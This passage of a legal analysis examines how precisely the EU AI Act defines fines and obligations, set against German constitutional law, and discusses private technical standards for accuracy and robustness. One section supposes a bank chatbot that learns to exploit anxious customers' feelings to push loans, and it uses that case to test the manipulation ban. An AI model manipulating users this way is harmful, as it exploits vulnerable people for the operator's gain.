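In 2020 (BVerfGE 153, 310) the Court upheld a similar clause in the food and feed code. That clause also referred to EU rules and relied on an ordinance to designate the offences, but it covered only EU rules whose content matched commands or prohibitions that the government could have issued under listed provisions of the code. Parliament had thus set the limits of what could be punished, and the ordinance filled in the detail. A penal clause may therefore refer to EU law if parliament sets those limits itself.

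Section 15 should pass this test easily. It lists each offence, such as failing to carry out a required fundamental rights assessment, and leaves none for a ministry to designate. It also refers to the AI Act "in the version of 13 June 2024". Because this reference is fixed, a later EU amendment cannot create a new offence under section 15 without a vote in the Bundestag.

The EU was less careful in Article 75c, which it added in July 2026. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that is part of very large online platforms and search engines. It may fine the companies concerned for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those missing from the ordinary list in Article 99(4).

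Taken literally, this includes Article 4, which requires companies to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but doesn't require any particular level of it. A developer could face a fine of up to 3% of turnover without being able to tell how much training is enough. Article 103(2) of the Basic Law would make such a clause hard to defend in a German statute, but the AI Office applies EU law and answers to the Court of Justice.

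### A persuasive chatbot under both tests

Suppose a German bank trains its website chatbot to increase loan sign-ups. The chatbot makes no false statements, but it learns that anxious customers are more likely to sign if it first expresses sympathy and then returns to the offer several times. One customer, who had twice declined, takes out a €15,000 loan and falls behind on the payments. BaFin considers a fine under Article 5(1)(a).

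BaFin would have to establish that:

- the chatbot used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- their aim or effect was to distort the customer's behaviour materially, by "appreciably" impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
- she therefore made a decision she would not otherwise have made;
- this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to do so.

The second and third points are less vague than they look, because the EU took most of their wording from its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which courts have applied for years. "Purposefully" is harder to apply, because the bank aimed to make sales and the chatbot found the technique by itself. "Significant harm" is also difficult, because the loan may be disastrous for this customer but only a nuisance for a richer one.

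If Article 5(1)(a) were a German provision, the Constitutional Court would probably uphold it. In borderline cases, Article 103(2) requires only that people can recognise a risk of punishment, and a bank that trains software to exploit anxiety can recognise that risk. The fine would be more open to challenge. In a 2010 decision on breach of trust, a very broadly worded offence, the Court required judges to make the offence more precise. It also forbade them to merge one element of an offence into another, and it overturned a conviction because the lower courts had not properly established the financial loss. BaFin therefore could not infer from the bad loan that the chatbot had impaired the customer's judgment. It would need separate evidence of impairment, such as a comparison with customers who saw a neutral version, and a reasoned estimate of the harm.

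The provision would also be valid under the EU test, and the fine would be more likely to be upheld. The bank is a professional with lawyers, and under *AC-Treuhand* it cannot rely on novelty alone. It could still argue that no adviser could have predicted where sympathetic selling becomes manipulation. Recital 29 gives the bank some support, since common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative. But under the same recital, BaFin need not prove an intention to cause harm. The choice of test would therefore affect how much an authority has to prove in a close case more than it would affect the validity of Article 5(1)(a).

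### Will guidelines and case law make the terms precise?

Defenders of the Act can reply that it is unfair to judge these terms in isolation, since recitals, Commission guidelines and future judgments will clarify them. This is a good reply under the EU test, because foreseeability depends on everything a well-advised company could consult. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion and list factors for assessing harm, including its severity, duration and reversibility.

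But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that follows them has a strong argument against a fine from the Commission, which should not punish what it has publicly allowed. A German judge may still read the Act more strictly. The guidelines can also hurt a company, because an authority will cite them to show that the company should have foreseen the fine. Recitals can also guide interpretation but cannot override an article, and the exclusion of software that only follows human-written rules appears in recital 12, not in Article 3(1).

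Case law is more likely to clarify vague terms here than in secret surveillance, because a company always learns that an authority has fined it and has good reason to sue. However, the first company fined bears the cost of that clarification. Some disputes will never reach a court, because Article 75b lets the AI Office close a case by accepting binding commitments from the company. The Office must publish the main content of these decisions, but they clarify the meaning of "significant harm" less than a judgment would.

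Under the KI-MIG, public bodies can ask the Bundesnetzagentur whether a particular system counts as AI or as high-risk, even though German authorities cannot fine them. Companies can be fined, but the corresponding provision offers them only general information and guidance. A company can get closer supervision by joining a regulatory sandbox, where authorities oversee the testing of new systems.

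### When the rules apply

Guidance has also come late. In recital 40 of the amendment in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, the legislature cites delays in standards, specifications and guidelines as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The timetable is now:

- **2 February 2025:** the definitions and the original prohibitions, including Article 5(1)(a).
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models and the rules on penalties, except Article 101.
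- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining provisions, including the Commission's power to impose fines under Article 101.
- **2 December 2026:** the new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products.

The manipulation ban applied for two days before the Commission issued its guidelines. Providers of high-risk systems have gained more than a year to wait for theirs. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the new duties unless their design later changes "significantly", so the Act's coverage of older systems also depends on an open-ended term.

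## Technical standards written by private bodies

The AI Act's high-risk rules start late largely because their technical standards are late. These standards are written by two private associations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering). Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, according to Euronews (2025). DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, represents Germany in CEN. The standards may determine what words like "appropriate" mean in practice, which raises the question of whether a legislature can meet the demand for precision by letting a private committee supply it.

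### From a broad duty to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern:

1. The Act states a duty in open terms. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards. It sent a first request, M/593, in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with M/613.
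3. A joint committee of the two associations, JTC 21, drafts the text. National delegations prepare the drafts, outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The citation gives the number and title, not the text.
5. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

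This presumption makes compliance much easier to prove. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a provider can point to a shared method instead of defending each part of its own approach. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes lawsuits more likely.

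The European Commission described its role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers and explain the Act to the experts, but they do not draft the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. Even after the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

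If the associations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications". These create the same presumption, and a provider that departs from them must show that its solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, although it was worried about the delays and was considering guidance as a stopgap.

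### The first finished standard

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard the committee had completed for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work but does not settle how well a system must perform. Its legal effect is also open to argument, because the European Commission described the presumption of conformity in its 2025 request as covering Articles 9 to 15, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17.

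The standards for Article 15 are further behind. JTC 21 submitted its cybersecurity draft for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date. In January 2026 the committee was still drafting prEN 18229-2, the standard on accuracy and robustness.

### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines what a provider has to decide before it can call a system accurate enough. The paper reports no experiment but goes through the steps of a normal performance test and checks what the Act and the existing standards prescribe at each step. Its example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer.

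Melanoma is rare, so a program that always answers "no melanoma" can be right more than 99% of the time and still be useless. Suppose 100,000 people use a screening app, 200 of them have melanoma, and the provider can choose between two programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 200 | 190 | 140 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 5,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 95.0% | 99.4% |
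| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 95% | 70% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 3.7% | 21.9% |

Program B has better accuracy and precision, while A has better recall. A finds 50 more melanomas but raises 4,500 more false alarms, or 90 for each additional melanoma. Doctors can measure how a late diagnosis or a needless examination affects a patient, but no measurement can determine how many needless examinations one earlier diagnosis is worth. A provider makes that value judgment, knowingly or not, when it chooses the metric.

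Providers can also combine several metrics into one score, but choosing the weights involves the same judgment, which is then harder for an authority to see. Whose errors count depends on the test data. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of dark-skinned patients but too few dark-skinned women to reveal that the program fails them. The pass mark depends on what the software replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a program that takes over check-ups from dermatologists should outperform them, while a weaker one may be good enough to support general practitioners.

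Annex IV of the Act requires providers to document and justify their metrics and to report accuracy for the groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used. An authority can therefore see and question the choice of metrics, but the Act sets no minimum score for it to apply.

Robustness means, roughly, that performance stays stable when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word means nothing until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which changes. The paper compares two studies of similar image classifiers. In one, researchers used six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths, to test a program that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples. In the other, researchers trained a program to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American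 X-rays. Both teams measured the drop in the same score, but passing one test would be little evidence that a program could pass the other.

### Will the standards close the gap?

Technical standards will probably resolve the vagueness of AI regulation only in part. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to prescribe a procedure and leave value judgments to providers, because European standards bodies usually avoid making such judgments and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates. Bisconti and Galisai are more optimistic about standards but agree that a general standard cannot set thresholds for every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

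The Commission's checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, which is a kind of determinacy requirement, but also to avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a standard could meet both requirements for the word "appropriate".

Tamponi and colleagues propose standards for individual domains, with a repository of recommended tests that providers help to update. A hospital supplier would learn much more from such a standard than from a general one. But the proposal would also give private experts more influence over what the law means in practice, which would strengthen the complaint about private rule-making.

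### The objection to private rule-making

The complaint is that an unelected committee gives content to a term the legislature left open, and that people may have to pay to read the result. The iTeh Standards page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, sells EN 18286 as a download. JTC 21's working papers are confidential, and the online platform it uses names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

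Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the standards work. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire by a JTC 21 task group. The Commission has no official figures of its own, and a headcount does not show who writes the text. Still, JTC 21 does not seem to be purely an industry group. An association of small businesses leads the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

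In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, though the standards bodies should be more transparent. This answers the charge that the Commission merely rubber-stamps standards, but does not settle whether the legislature should have decided more itself.

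### How German law treats DIN standards

German constitutional law has dealt with a similar problem in dynamic references, where a statute adopts another text in its current version, so that a change to that text changes the law without a vote in parliament. The Constitutional Court does not prohibit such references, but in its 2022 judgment on Bavaria's domestic intelligence service (BVerfGE 162, 1) it required the legislature to keep responsibility for weighing the fundamental rights at stake. The Court is stricter when private parties write the other text. In a 1983 case about benefits for former miners that depended on collective agreements (BVerfGE 64, 208), it held that the state may not subject citizens without limit to rules made by bodies that have no democratic mandate and to which those citizens do not belong.

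German courts have avoided most conflicts over DIN standards by denying that the standards are law. In 1998, in a dispute about soundproofing, the Federal Court of Justice called them private technical rules that serve as recommendations (BGHZ 139, 16). A builder who follows one may still have built badly, because the standard may lag behind good practice. The Federal Administrative Court warned in 1987 that industry representatives bring their interests into DIN committees, so judges should not treat the results as pure expertise (BVerwGE 77, 285). In 2010 it ruled that a municipality whose development plan refers to a DIN standard must make sure that the people affected can find out what the standard requires, for example by keeping a copy at the town hall (4 BN 21.10).

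Germany also has its own presumptions. Under section 49 of the Energy Industry Act, the law presumes that an electrical installation meets the generally recognised technical rules if it complies with the rules of VDE, a private engineering association. Article 40 of the AI Act arguably has a stronger safeguard, since a public authority reviews each standard before it can create a presumption. The Commission also cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026, so JTC 21 cannot change the content of the presumption simply by publishing a new edition.

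A German statute built like Article 40 would therefore probably survive constitutional review if it left matters such as test methods or record-keeping to private standards. It would be more open to challenge if a standard set how many people a system may wrongly reject for a loan or a job, because the essential-matters doctrine would require parliament to provide at least the main criteria for that.

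### The EU rules on delegation and access

*Meroni* (1958) limits delegation in EU law. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scrap-metal subsidy scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under strict supervision, but not wide discretion. Critics of the standards system argue that deciding which errors are tolerable involves such wide discretion. The usual answer is that the Commission has delegated nothing, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it.

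The Court came close to the question in *James Elliott* (2016). A contractor sued its supplier over crushed stone containing pyrite, which had swelled and cracked the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It reasoned that the Commission initiates and monitors the work on these standards and that the essential requirements in the legislation strictly govern their content. This reasoning is weaker for AI than for crushed stone, because a requirement of "appropriate" accuracy does little to constrain the content of a standard.

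People should be able to read standards that are law. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a case about measuring cigarette emissions, the Court of Justice held that standards the EU has not published in the Official Journal cannot bind the general public, but can bind manufacturers, who have access to them through the standards bodies. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two organisations had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and required the Commission to grant access.

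The European Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards on request. Since October 2026 these should include EN 18286, even though shops still sell it. But the Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this view, the public can't see the reasons for a rule even after it applies. A Commission evaluation of the EU's standardisation regulation, published in June 2025, found that groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

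### Are the standards really voluntary?

Standards are legally voluntary, and this is the main defence of the system. A provider may prove compliance in another way, and the duty in Article 15 remains the only binding rule. But a provider that does not use a standard must devise its own proof, persuade an authority that has nothing to compare it with, and risk a fine if it fails. The European Commission says that companies use standards for legal certainty.

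Harmonised standards are voluntary, but for some systems a provider that does not fully apply them may face a stricter assessment procedure under the Act. Under Article 43, a provider of biometric identification software may generally assess its own product if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to assess it. In *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court of Justice also looked beyond the formal status of standards and stressed how important the presumption of conformity makes them for businesses.

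The defence is stronger where it relies on courts and authorities. The presumption is rebuttable, and under Article 82 an authority can act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. In *James Elliott*, the Court held that the standard did not bind the Irish judge in the contract dispute. Affected people therefore keep some protection if a standard is poor, but the provider loses some of the certainty the standard was supposed to offer. The provider would still have a good argument against a fine, as it would if it had followed the Commission's guidelines.

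### An analogy with police software

In its 2023 judgment on police data analysis, the Constitutional Court set conditions for leaving technical detail to the authorities. These conditions apply to German surveillance powers and not to EU product standards, so the comparison is only an analogy:

| Condition for police software | Closest equivalent under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Parliament sets the basic limits itself | The Act lists the high-risk uses and the duties, but not the tolerable error |
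| A public authority works out the detail | A private committee drafts and the Commission approves |
| The authority documents and publishes its criteria | Anyone can request a cited standard, but the drafting papers stay confidential |
| A data protection officer compares practice with the criteria | Supervisory authorities check systems, and outside bodies assess some of them in advance |

The largest gap is in the first row. The EU could narrow it without putting numbers into the Act. For instance, it could require that missed cases and false alarms be weighed according to the harm they do to the people affected, and that providers publish the result. JTC 21 could then work out how to measure both.

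The analogy is also imperfect in a way that favours the Act. Police software interferes with the rights of the people it analyses, whereas Article 15 restricts companies to protect such people. Article 15 is therefore closer to the nuclear safety rule that the Constitutional Court upheld in Kalkar. But that rule required every necessary precaution, which is a stricter standard than "appropriate". A provider that has to pay for better performance also has a reason to interpret "appropriate" as requiring little.
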